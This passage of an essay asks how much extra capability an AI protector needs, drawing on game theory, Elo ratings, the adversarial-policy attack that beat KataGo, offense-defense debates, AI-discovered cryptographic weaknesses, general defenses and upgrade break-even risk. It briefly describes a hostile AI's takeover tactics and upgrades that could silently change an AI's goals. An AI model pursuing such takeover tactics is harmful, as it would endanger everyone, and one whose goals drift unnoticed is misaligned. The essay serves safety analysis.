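*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) let AI attackers and defenders adapt to each other for eight generations. In one simulation a car had to drive 60 meters along a clear road, and in another a humanoid robot had to walk 3 meters. In the driving simulation, new attacks beat old defenses, the defenders recovered some of the lost ground, and the attackers then began to target the defense itself. This looks like a Red Queen race, but eight generations are too few to show whether it would have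 ended, and each simulation was run only once.

### A guarantee that holds against anyone

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies has a minimax value, an average result that each player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. A player who already has an optimal strategy can't improve that guarantee by getting smarter.

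Suppose a guard has to protect two warehouses, one holding $3 million of goods and the other $1 million. Each night the guard watches one warehouse and a thief breaks into one. If they choose the same warehouse, the thief gets nothing. Otherwise the thief takes everything in the unguarded one.

| Guard's plan | Average loss if the thief picks the $3 million warehouse | Average loss if the thief picks the $1 million warehouse |
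|---|---|---|
| Always watch the larger one | $0 | $1 million |
| Toss a coin | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Watch the larger one 75% of the time, at random | $0.75 million | $0.75 million |

Under the third plan, the average loss is the same whichever warehouse the thief picks. To find this plan, let p be the share of nights the guard spends at the larger warehouse. The average losses, in millions of dollars, are 3(1 − p) if the thief picks the larger warehouse and p if he picks the smaller, and they are equal when p = 3/4. The thief can also guarantee an average of $750,000 by picking the larger warehouse a quarter of the time, so against a thief who plays well, a superintelligent guard would lose as much on average as one who had done this short calculation.

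The guaranteed result can still be poor. The guard loses $750,000 a night on average, and a second guard would cut that to zero. The guarantee also depends on secrecy, because a thief who could see where the guard was each night would rob the other warehouse and take $1.5 million on average. So the ceiling depends on the number of guards and on what each side can observe, much as it does for responses that need equipment.

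More intelligence can still help against an opponent who makes mistakes. If the thief always went to the larger warehouse, a guard who noticed could stay there and lose nothing. Similarly, *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that adapts to an opponent's earlier hands. It won much more from several deliberately flawed strategies while staying competitive against optimal ones. But exploiting a pattern is risky, because a clever thief might visit the larger warehouse for a week, wait until the guard stopped moving around, and then take $1 million from the smaller one.

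A guarantee about the average result also allows disasters in individual cases. The program Obscuro plays Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board, at a superhuman level. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) explains that Obscuro takes some risks that make sense against a perfect opponent, and that one of them occasionally makes it lose within two moves. Anybody who plays the right moves as White therefore has some chance of beating it. For a protector, one such loss could be a catastrophe, and even an optimal strategy may leave some risk that adds up over the years.

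Checkers shows that people can sometimes find an optimal strategy for a fairly complicated game. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Dozens of computers had worked on the problem, on and off, since 1989. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, but the proof took only about 10¹⁴ calculations. To prove that a player can avoid losing, the computers had to check every move the opponent might make but only one good reply to each. Schaeffer's program can hold any opponent to a draw, so a smarter program could do better only by winning more often against players who make mistakes.

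### Where real conflicts differ

The thief in the example can only choose a warehouse. A real thief could also bribe the guard, dig a tunnel or steal the schedule, and a clever enough one might do something nobody has thought of. Von Neumann's guarantee covers only the moves included in the game as modeled.

Even when the rules are fixed, an optimal strategy can take too much computation to find. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. An optimal strategy exists for the full-sized board, but nobody knows it, so players can keep improving for a very long time.

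Most conflicts between states aren't zero-sum either, because a war can leave both sides worse off. Each side can still work out the best result it can guarantee by itself, but that result may be far worse than what it could get by agreement. A smarter protector might therefore gain more from negotiating than from fighting better.

With three or more parties, stronger defense can backfire. The Course Correct, a blog about catastrophic risk, gives a fictional example in which Countryland builds impenetrable walls against its neighbors. One of them, Stateground, has secretly stockpiled biological weapons but never used them, for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls remove that fear and make an attack more likely. The blog concludes that each pair of opponents and each objective has a separate balance between offense and defense. In Countryland's case, an alliance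 with Stateground might have been safer than the walls.

### How much a lead is worth

In a contest that neither side can solve, what matters may be the capability margin, meaning how far the protector's ability exceeds that of its strongest opponent. The Elo system behind chess ratings gives a simple way to estimate what a margin is worth. A player with a lead of d points has an expected score of

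1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. The table treats each attack as a game that the protector either wins or loses. The last column uses results from Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, who found that chess programs with ten times the computing power were rated about 242 points higher. In Go the figure was 246.

| Protector's lead | Share of attacks stopped | Attacks out of 1,000 that succeed | Computing power needed, compared with the opponent |
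|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 500 | The same |
| 400 points | 91% | 91 | 45 times as much |
| 800 points | 99% | 10 | 2,000 times as much |
| 1,200 points | 99.9% | 1 | 91,000 times as much |

Each tenfold cut in failures takes roughly another 400 rating points, which at the rate seen in chess requires 45 times as much computing power. The first 400 points stop 409 more attacks in every thousand, the next 400 stop 81, and the last 400 stop 9. A protector could reasonably stop improving after the second step if the attacks are burglaries, but preventing those last 9 would be worth an enormous effort if each attack could kill a billion people.

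The computing figures are only a rough guide. Thompson and colleagues used programs from 1957 to 2019, and the later ones had better algorithms as well as faster computers, so some of the 242 points may come from the algorithms. Very large leads are also hard to check. The developers of Stockfish, the strongest chess program, say it is now so far ahead of people that nobody can really measure the gap. To measure it, a person would have to play Stockfish until they had at least a handful of draws and wins.

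### What happens near the top of chess

Nobody has solved chess, but the best programs may be near a ceiling when they play from balanced openings. Stockfish's developers report that close to 100% of such games between top programs of similar strength end in draws. We would expect this if perfect play leads to a draw and both programs rarely make a decisive mistake.

In October 2021, rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* measured how much programs gain from more thinking time by pitting each one against a copy of itself that had twice as long per move.

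| Program | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 seconds | 4 to 8 seconds | 8 to 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | +121 | +114 | +124 | +112 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | +88 | +81 | +74 | +54 |
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | +38 | +35 | +15 | +24 |

The weakest of these programs gained over 100 points from every doubling, while the strongest gained 15 to 38. Stockfish 14 drew 84% of its games in the first match and 89% in the last. Returns to thinking time clearly diminished, but the extra time still won some games. Some people in the 1990s wrongly expected every game to end in a draw once programs could look 14 moves ahead (counting each player's moves separately).

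Ratings make the slowdown look bigger than it is, because draws shrink the gaps between them. If one program wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79, its rating lead is only about 60 points, even though it lost about a tenth as often as its opponent. *Useful data*, a collection of Stockfish test results, also measures how much more time an old version needs to match a new one. Stockfish 14, from 2021, needed about 6 times as long as Stockfish 17, from 2024, in short games and about 16 times as long in longer ones. The better software was therefore worth at least several doublings of speed.

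The same tests show how this affects a player that only has to avoid losing. In the longer games, the two versions had equal time and played 35,840 pairs of games from fairly balanced openings, swapping colors within each pair. Stockfish 17 came out ahead in 13,475 pairs, behind in 131, and level in the rest. Three years of improvement had made it very hard for the older version to gain anything, but it still avoided defeat in most pairs. If a protector's task is similar and a draw counts as success, the protector can be almost safe even from a somewhat stronger opponent.

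Results from the Top Chess Engine Championship probably don't contradict this, although draws in its finals have become less common. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists 81 draws in the 100-game final of late 2019, 50 in 2023 and 36 in 2026. The programs don't choose how these games begin. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) notes that an organizer picked the openings and that the programs had almost no freedom to depart from them. Openings that favor one side produce fewer draws, so the decline probably reflects the organizers' choices more than the programs' skill.

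In chess, the starting position can strongly affect the result even when the players are equally skilled. When Stockfish plays itself from a level position, almost every game is a draw, but a side that it evaluates as a full pawn ahead wins about half the time. A protector might therefore do better to improve its position before a conflict begins, for example by removing easy targets, than to become more skilled once it has started.

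Human chess has moved in the same direction. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) found that draws become more common as players get stronger in correspondence chess, where players are usually allowed to consult computers. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) looked at ordinary tournament games after September 2020, when a much stronger version of Stockfish became available for free. In 36 of the next 38 months, the share of draws was higher than in any month before the COVID-19 pandemic. The stronger program may have helped both players avoid losing, but the pandemic also changed how people prepared and played, and the study couldn't separate the two effects.

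### A large lead with a hole in it

The assumption behind Elo ratings, that players can be ranked on a single scale, can fail badly in the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

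The attacking program was bad at Go, and amateurs could beat it. It won by practicing against a frozen copy of KataGo until it found positions that KataGo misjudged. An early version tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. After the researchers blocked that trick, a new version won by letting KataGo build a large ring of stones and then capturing it. Human experts learned to use this method without a computer's help.

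An amateur can beat a program that beats KataGo, even though KataGo easily beats the amateur. No set of Elo ratings can describe these results. A high rating shows that a player does well against ordinary opponents, but a protector also needs low exploitability. Exploitability is how much more than the minimax value an opponent can get by targeting the protector's weaknesses.

More search helped KataGo surprisingly little against the attacker. With 10 million steps of search per move, far more than it needs to beat the best human players, it still lost 72% of its games.

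Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to repair the weakness.

| Repair | Against the original attacker | Against a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Train KataGo on examples of the attack | Never lost | Lost 92% of games |
| Alternate nine rounds of attack and defense training | Lost very few games | Lost 81% of games at a moderate amount of search |
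| Build a Go program on a different type of neural network | Lost 2.5% of games | Lost 78% of games |

In the first case, the new attacker needed only 8% as much computing power as the defense had used. Tseng and colleagues conclude that Go currently favors attackers, even though resisting any one known attack takes little computing power.

The repairs made attacks harder. After the nine rounds of training, the new attacker that won 81% of games at moderate search won 4% when the defender searched eight times as much. But a different attacker still won 42% against a defender that searched far more. Finding the attacks during those nine rounds took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, so more efficient ways to find attacks might eventually let the defender train against nearly all of them.

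These experiments also favored the attacker by letting it play any number of games against a defender that never changed. A protector could keep outsiders from running copies of it, or keep learning while they searched for weaknesses. KataGo can't read the short explanation that teaches a beginner to defend against the ring attack. A protector that understands language could perhaps fix such a weakness as soon as somebody pointed it out, although *AutoDojo* shows that these systems have plenty of weaknesses of their own.

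A protector may therefore gain much less safety from getting better in general than from looking for its own worst mistakes. Intelligence could be very useful for that search, but the benefit wouldn't necessarily show up as a higher rating.

### Does technology change who wins?

If offense and defense usually improve together, a protector might need only a small advantage to keep things as they are. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) argues that history shows little sign of large shifts in favor of attackers or defenders. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, but hackers have neither taken over the internet nor been stopped. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of the world's people killed in war each year varied widely between 1400 and 2013 but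 showed almost no long-run trend.

He suggests that this is because almost everyone has to both attack and defend. An invading army has to defend the land it takes, and hackers need to protect their own computers. A technology that makes attacks easier therefore also threatens the attackers.

The arms race argument would also predict a steady death rate. Armies in 1940 were far more capable than armies in 1640, and a country that had kept its swords and horses would have lost almost immediately. Tabarrok's evidence suggests that progress on both sides roughly cancels out, which gives neither side a reason to stop.

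Several readers disputed the evidence. Ben Stewart pointed to castles, which cannons made obsolete, and to machine guns and barbed wire, which favored defenders in the First World War. Wei Dai noted that someone who wants to destroy the world with a biological weapon has nothing to defend, so Tabarrok's explanation doesn't cover the case that worries people most. Gwern added that states could have built far more destructive nuclear weapons than they did. Perhaps fewer than ten governments have ever been in a position to consider it, so their decisions not to are little evidence of what a larger number of people would do.

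Another reader, finm, suggested that faster technology could favor attackers if part of the defense can't speed up. For instance, suppose an attack takes 10 days, while the defense takes 5 days of work and 1 day for officials to approve it, so the defense is ready in time. If technology makes everything except the approval ten times as fast, the attack takes 1 day and the defense takes 1.5 days, which is too late.

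Cullen O'Keefe's *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024) gives four reasons why the historical record doesn't reassure him about a conflict between people and a hostile AI. One is that deaths are a poor measure of the offense-defense balance, since strong defenses can make a war longer and deadlier. He thinks territory might be a better measure, and notes that four countries now control about 30% of the world's land, whereas the four most powerful groups 100,000 years ago surely controlled less than 1%.

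His second reason is probably the most important. An attacker doesn't need a lasting advantage if it can use a brief one to conquer its opponent for good. Many societies have been destroyed this way, and it didn't help them that their conquerors later had to defend themselves. Tabarrok's long-run average could be stable even while individual societies disappeared.

O'Keefe also argues that an AI might use weapons that can't hurt it. If it no longer needed human workers, it could make the air unbreathable without having to protect itself. He also notes that the worst wars have become deadlier. No conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 in every 100,000 people in the world, but several in each later century did. A reader replied that wars may just have grown to involve more of the world at once. The English Civil War, for example, killed about 4.5% of the country's people but hardly affected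 the global figure.

Tabarrok's evidence seems fairly good for conflicts between states that both want to survive, but much weaker for the threats a protector is meant to prevent. Those threats come from people or machines with little to defend, and the harm from a single success could be permanent.

### A protector with no equal

O'Keefe's point about brief advantages also works in the protector's favor. A protector with a lead of a few years could use it to prevent anyone else from building a comparable system. Its opponents would then be people with ordinary tools, and the arms race would slow or stop. Goertzel's comparison of the AI nanny to a person supervising chimps describes this situation.

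The Elo formula gives a rough estimate of the lead such a protector would need. With 100 serious attempts at catastrophe a year and a target of 0.01% yearly risk, it could let only one attempt in a million succeed, which requires a lead of about 2,400 points. If it could reduce the attempts to 10 a year, 2,000 points would be enough. At the historical chess rate, gaining the extra 400 points takes 45 times as much computing power, so preventing attempts could take far fewer resources than getting better at stopping them.

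The lead would also have to last. Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs improved by about 38 points a year on average. If a protector stopped improving while its opponents continued at that rate, its failures would increase tenfold about every 11 years, and a 2,400-point lead would disappear in about 64 years. If the protector slowed its opponents to a tenth of that rate, the yearly risk would still rise from 0.01% to about 0.8% over the 200 years that Goertzel proposed. That is a serious danger, so a protector that planned to stop improving would have to prevent almost all improvement by its opponents or start much further ahead.

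KataGo lost at Go to a much weaker program partly because it never changed while the attacker practiced. This suggests another danger for a protector that couldn't learn at all, because its opponents would have centuries to find a mistake. Goertzel's inhibition on rapid self-improvement wouldn't have to prevent the nanny from fixing particular mistakes.

The protector would also have to notice anybody who broke its rules. A secret project to build a rival AI could wipe out a huge lead within a few years, or much faster if the rival could improve itself. Whether the protector could find such a project would depend on how much its sensors recorded. Greater skill at winning conflicts would not help much if it found the project too late.

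## Can a protector prepare for attacks nobody has invented yet?

A player of noughts and crosses can always avoid losing because the rules allow only a few moves, but nobody has a complete list of the ways to harm people. An attacker needs only one that the protector has missed, and the protector can never show that it has thought of them all. New kinds of attack are therefore the hardest case for the view that the returns to intelligence level off in protection.

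In September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction almost immediately afterward, and the first atomic bomb exploded less than twelve years later. A protector that had relied on Rutherford, the world's leading expert on the atom, would not have listed nuclear weapons as a threat.

A statistical method by Alan Turing and I. J. Good can help a little by estimating the chance that the next attack will be of a new type. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of attacks recorded. If a protector has recorded 1,000 attacks, and six types have each occurred once, the next attack has about a 0.6% chance of being a new type. But the estimate assumes that attackers will keep choosing their methods as they did before. It would probably be far too low once a much smarter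 attacker appeared, which is when the protector would need it most.

### What it means for a code to be hard to break

Cryptographers have always had to prepare for attacks that don't exist yet. Most encryption on the internet depends on a calculation that is quick in one direction and seems to be very slow in reverse. Multiplying 53 by 61 on paper to get 3,233 takes a few seconds, but finding the two factors of 3,233 takes longer. A computer can multiply two prime numbers of about 300 digits each almost instantly, but no published method lets an ordinary computer find those primes from their product in a useful amount of time.

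Nobody has proved that there is no quick method for solving these problems. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) describes them as problems that people have found very difficult, and that difficulty depends on the abilities of the people who have tried as well as on the problems themselves.

When cryptographers say they have proved a code secure, they usually mean that breaking it is at least as hard as solving some other problem. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) criticizes one such proof, from 2012, which covers a family of codes called ring-LWE. The proof assumes that certain problems about "ideal lattices" are hard, and the blog argues that no expert would rely on that assumption today.

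A proof with no such assumption would also settle the P versus NP question, which was still open in early December 2026. Even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't be enough to show that a code is secure, because it would show only that some cases of certain problems are hard, while a secure code needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to find. One-time pads are secure without any such assumption, but their long keys make them impractical for most purposes.

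Some of these problems may really be hard. If so, the codes that use them are already too strong for any attacker to break in a reasonable time, however intelligent it is. But nobody can yet distinguish such a code from one with an undiscovered weakness.

### What AI found in lattice cryptography

A large enough quantum computer could break most of the encryption that the internet has traditionally used. The US standards agency NIST has therefore approved replacements, and the two main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are regular grids of points. Finding the grid point closest to a pencil mark is easy on a sheet of paper, but in hundreds of dimensions it seems to be extremely slow even for a quantum computer.

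Some lattices have extra structure that makes them more efficient to use. For example, a computer can rebuild a structured table of 256 by 256 numbers from 256 of them, instead of storing all 65,536. The smallest version of ML-KEM has a public key of 800 bytes, while FrodoKEM, a similar system without the structure, needs 9,616. But an attacker might also find a way to exploit the structure.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers reporting results that an internal Claude model found. One describes a quantum attack on certain structured lattices, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

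The new attack matters because of how the number of steps it takes grows with n, the size of each structured block. The table illustrates this with invented formulas, in which the old attack takes 2^(n/4) steps and the new one takes 2^(20(log₂ n)²).

| Size of each block (n) | Steps for the old attack | Steps for the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^64 | 2^1,280 |
| 1,024 | 2^256 | 2^2,000 |
| 16,384 | 2^4,096 | 2^3,920 |
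| 65,536 | 2^16,384 | 2^5,120 |

The new attack is much worse at small sizes and much better at very large ones. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the standards use sizes of 256, 512 or 1,024, far below those at which the attack would have an advantage.

Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), CIRG concludes that the attack falls far short of breaking ML-KEM or ML-DSA. Even 2^1,000 quantum operations, a number far larger than the about 2^266 atoms in the observable universe, would be far too few to break the smallest versions. Stronger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA add more blocks of size 256 instead of using larger blocks, so they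 don't move toward the sizes at which the attack works well.

CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon and doesn't know whether the improvements will ever threaten the standards. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. It also told organizations to switch to the new standards much faster, because a far smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the older codes.

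It took time to understand what the results meant. Before the papers came out, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that nobody could still consider two of the main structured problems hard for quantum computers. After reading them, he added that the computation needed for the attack also grows exponentially with the number of blocks, so the effect on real systems might depend strongly on whether somebody can remove that obstacle. Tsai (2026) quotes this qualification in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*.

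### A weakness found and a reason for trust

There is even clearer evidence that people had missed something in HAWK, a proposed digital signature system that also uses lattices. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened it. According to *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*, from the vendor newsletter qtonicquantum, HAWK had been open to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. Its designers had known about the attack for weeks, but withdrew HAWK 17 hours after the attack became public.

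HAWK was only a candidate, but AI has also found weaknesses in codes that people use every day. On December 2, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found these weaknesses, which had always existed in the underlying mathematics. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's new standards.

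The companies haven't said which codes are weak. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the agencies' advice that the weakness is in 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect a large share of web traffic. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, lists this among several guesses that may or may not come from people with inside knowledge.

These discoveries are strong evidence against a ceiling near the human level. A protector as good as the best human cryptographers of 2025 would have approved codes that a smarter attacker could weaken. It would also have had no warning, because a flawed code works normally until somebody discovers the flaw.

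A new attack can also expose messages sent before it was invented. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. Suppose a hospital must keep its records private for 30 years and needs 5 years to change its encryption. A record sent just before the change must stay secret until 35 years from now, so the encryption the hospital uses today has to resist any attack invented in that time. The hospital can't take back messages somebody has already copied, however quickly it reacts to a new attack.

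But the same search also gives people better reasons to trust the codes that survive it, because a smarter searcher is less likely to miss a weakness. Suppose a cryptographer thinks that a code has a 50% chance of containing a serious weakness. If a searcher who would find such a weakness 20% of the time looks and finds nothing, the chance falls only to 44%. If the searcher would have found it 80% of the time, the chance falls to 17%.

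This is roughly what happened with lattices. Anthropic found no faster attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no faster quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. Valsorda argues that even the attack should increase confidence in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, because AI companies have evidently been trying to break them and this is the best they have found.

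Valsorda's argument would be stronger if the companies published all their attempts. They kept other findings secret for good reasons, so outsiders can't be sure that the published attack is their best. CIRG asks them to report what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they put into each. Without that information, nobody can tell whether a failed search is more like the 20% case or the 80% case. A failed search by today's AI is also less reassuring about a much smarter attacker.

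The cryptographer Matthew Green thinks AI has become good at attacking codes at an ideal time, because the world is already replacing them (quoted in Willison, 2026). But this holds only if AI doesn't break all of the hard math problems that codes rely on. In a scenario computer scientists call Minicrypt, people who already share a secret key could still communicate safely, but strangers could no longer agree on a key over an open line. That would make a purchase from a new website much harder to protect.

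### Preparing for the next broken code

Some of the best precautions don't require knowing what the next attack will be. CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine codes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. Like Firefox's layers of protection, hybrids help most if their parts fail independently, but one new idea could weaken several codes. CIRG also recommends systems that let people replace a broken code quickly.

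Unstructured lattices are a similar precaution. When NIST chose its standards in 2022, Aaronson asked, "why dance on the ledge?" He thought people should accept larger keys to give an unknown attacker less structure to work with. The cr.yp.to blog carried a warning about structure months before Anthropic's attack appeared. Neither warning required inventing the attack, only seeing where one was likely. A protector can therefore prepare for some new attacks by looking for assumptions that seem fragile, which is probably easier than inventing the attacks first.

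These precautions are slow to put in place. An executive order from June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to finish replacing their codes, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their previous schedule. Soghoian worries that a rushed change will be far more expensive and cause important systems to fail. A smarter protector would help a lot if it could make the change quick and safe.

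### What computing theory rules out

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can correctly identify every computer virus. If a perfect detector existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the detector on its own code, then spreads if it is classified as harmless and does nothing if it is classified as a virus. The detector would be wrong either way, so a perfect one can't exist.

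The proof applies to a superintelligent detector as much as to a simple one, but it doesn't show that mistakes have to be common. A detector could be right about every program written so far and still fail on one that somebody builds to contradict it. Smarter detectors could keep reducing the number of mistakes forever, in which case returns would diminish without leveling off.

Cohen's proof also applies only to detectors that must give a correct yes-or-no answer every time. A defender can avoid the problem by refusing to run any program it can't prove safe. Suppose 1,000 programs include 10 viruses. A simple checker can prove that 600 of the harmless programs are safe, and a smarter one can prove that 980 are. If both checkers block everything else, neither lets in a virus, but the simple checker blocks 390 harmless programs and the smarter one blocks 10.

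For a defender with this policy, more intelligence makes the computer more useful but no safer, at least against the kinds of harm that the proofs cover. But people who can't run the programs they need may turn the checker off, so a company that already rejects unproven code might still want a smarter checker.

Refusal works well for software because a computer can wait for a proof before it runs anything. People can't wait for somebody to check the air before they breathe, but they can clean it without knowing what is in it.

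### Defenses that work against unknown threats

In late 1918, the influenza pandemic killed about a fifth of the people in Western Samoa. Nearby American Samoa had no deaths from it, because its governor had imposed a strict quarantine. He knew that ships carried the disease, though he didn't know what caused it. Scientists didn't isolate a human influenza virus until 1933.

Air filters and far-ultraviolet lamps could do something similar indoors. Far-ultraviolet light kills germs but hardly penetrates human skin. In a 2022 experiment, Ewan Eadie and colleagues sprayed bacteria into a room-sized chamber where ventilation replaced the air three times an hour. Five lamps reduced the living bacteria in the air by 98.4%. Ventilation alone would have needed about 187 air changes an hour to match that, 62 times the chamber's rate.

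How much this would slow a pandemic depends on how the disease spreads. Suppose 80% of infections come from shared indoor air and the rest from other routes, such as touch, and that airborne infections fall in proportion to the amount of clean air. The table shows how many people each infected person infects. An outbreak shrinks if that number is below 1.

| Clean air, compared with today | Virus that starts at 3 | Virus that starts at 15, like measles |
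|---|---|---|
| The same | 3.0 | 15 |
| 2 times | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| 4 times | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| 10 times | 0.84 | 4.2 |
| 62 times | 0.64 | 3.2 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 3.0 |

The benefit levels off in both columns, because perfectly clean air would still leave the infections that spread in other ways. This hardly matters for the less infectious virus, since six times as much clean air is enough to stop the outbreak from growing, and the lamps in the experiment provided far more. Clean air alone can't stop an outbreak of the more infectious virus from growing. But if another measure prevented three quarters of the infections that remained after the 62-fold improvement, each infected person would infect about 0.8 others on average, and that outbreak would shrink too.

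The experiment used bacteria in a small chamber without people moving around, so results in real buildings may be worse. The lamps also produce some ozone, which can irritate the lungs. But once installed, they need no intelligence to work. A smarter protector could make them cheaper or find something better, but after that it could do little more about that route of infection.

Protective masks also reach a limit. American workplace rules rate a well-fitted half-face respirator as reducing exposure tenfold. The rating is the same whether the filter lets through 5% of particles or 0.03%, because air leaks in around the edges. A better filter adds almost no protection until the seal improves. A full-face respirator, which seals better, can be rated for a fiftyfold reduction.

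Isolated backups protect data in much the same way. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware wiped out most of the shipping company Maersk's network, including almost every copy of the records that controlled who could log in. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* that one copy in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it. The company rebuilt its network from that copy. An attack through the network can't reach a disconnected disk however clever the attacker is, though somebody has to connect the disk occasionally to update it. A backup can't make stolen information secret again, and it is useless if the attacker quietly altered the records before anyone copied them.

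Each additional month of stored food saves lives until farmers can grow enough again after a disaster, and more grain beyond that is useless. A protector preparing for an unknown disaster doesn't know how long that recovery will take, and large reserves are expensive. At 2,100 calories a day, 8 billion people would need about 1.75 billion tonnes of grain a year. The world had roughly half that in storage in 2025, or about six months' supply. Adding another year's supply at $250 a tonne would cost nearly $440 billion, not counting storage. After a huge volcanic eruption or a nuclear war, smoke or dust could block sunlight for several years, so ways to grow food with little sunlight might be worth more than very large stores.

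Refuges are a last resort, since they don't protect anyone outside them. A few thousand people in an isolated place with their own food could survive a pandemic that killed everyone else, if they cut off outside contact before the disease reached them. The philosopher Nick Beckstead has argued that purpose-built refuges might add less protection than they seem to, because some submarines, islands and remote communities are already isolated.

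### Could these defenses replace foresight?

There is a good argument that general defenses could replace much of the skill a protector would otherwise need against new attacks. Nobody can list every possible attack, but people need a fairly short list of things to survive: air, water, food, shelter and a few systems such as electricity. Making each of these very hard to disrupt would give some protection even against weapons the protector had never imagined. If this stopped nine out of ten new attacks that would otherwise succeed, a protector that relied on skill alone would need about 45 times as much computing power to do the same, at the rate seen in chess.

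An intelligent attacker can see the defenses too, which weakens this argument. If every building had clean air, somebody designing a pathogen would look for one that spreads some other way. Clean air would probably still make the attacker's task much harder, but it would protect people less than one would expect from the figures for natural diseases. The defenses also have to be in place everywhere before an attack, and governments are often reluctant to pay for protection against something that nobody can describe.

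Control over dangerous materials has worked well for nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, as roughly enough for a bomb. Both are very difficult to make, and even a brilliant new bomb design would hardly help someone who had neither. Inspectors who keep track of these materials can therefore prevent many plots without predicting who the plotters will be.

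But this works only if the protector knows which materials matter, and a new invention can change which ones do. Bostrom's urn might contain a weapon that anyone could make from ordinary household goods. Biology is already closer to this than nuclear physics is. Companies that make DNA to order check each request against a list of dangerous sequences, but researchers led by Microsoft reported in 2025 that the checking software missed many AI-redesigned versions of known toxins. After an update, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The companies could instead refuse any sequence they didn't understand, as a strict computer refuses unproven programs, but that would block a lot of medical research. A smarter checker would block less of it, but would still have to work out what a sequence does in a living body, which may require experiments.

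Foresight is probably hardest to replace against a hostile AI, which could study the defenses, attack several needs at once and follow survivors into a refuge. Unlike a virus, it could also choose to cut off the electricity that runs the lamps.

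## How could a protector know that it is capable enough?

Keeping air clean and storing grain don't require a smarter protector, but one would still do most protective tasks at least somewhat better. That benefit alone doesn't justify further growth in capability, because the changes involved might also alter the AI's goals or add a fault that nobody notices until the AI acts on it. The sufficiency point is the level of capability at which further growth would no longer reduce total risk.

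### The break-even time

A protector's residual risk is a state risk, and the risk from upgrading the protector is a step risk, in terms that *State vs. step risk* credits to Bostrom. A state risk, such as an asteroid impact, adds up for as long as people remain exposed to it. A step risk comes from moving to a new state, and generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes.

Suppose a protector leaves a 0.02% yearly risk of catastrophe. An upgrade would cut this to 0.01%, but has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe itself. Each later year saves 0.01 percentage points of risk, so the upgrade takes about 100 years to pay for itself. In general, if the one-off risk is x and the yearly risk falls from a to b, the break-even time for small risks is about

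T = x/(a − b)

| Years of protection needed | Chance of surviving without the upgrade | Chance of surviving with it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.0% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 200 | 96.1% | 97.0% |
| 1,000 | 81.9% | 89.6% |
| 10,000 | 13.5% | 36.4% |

A protector that has to last only 50 years should refuse this upgrade, and one that has to last 1,000 should accept it.

The next table compares two protectors that both start with a yearly risk of 0.02% and can upgrade repeatedly. Each upgrade carries a 1% chance of disaster. For the first protector, every upgrade halves the yearly risk. The second is approaching a plateau, because no amount of intelligence can remove the last 0.01% of risk, and each upgrade halves only the rest.

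| Upgrade | Break-even time with no plateau | Break-even time with a plateau at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 years | 200 years |
| Second | 200 years | 400 years |
| Third | 400 years | 800 years |
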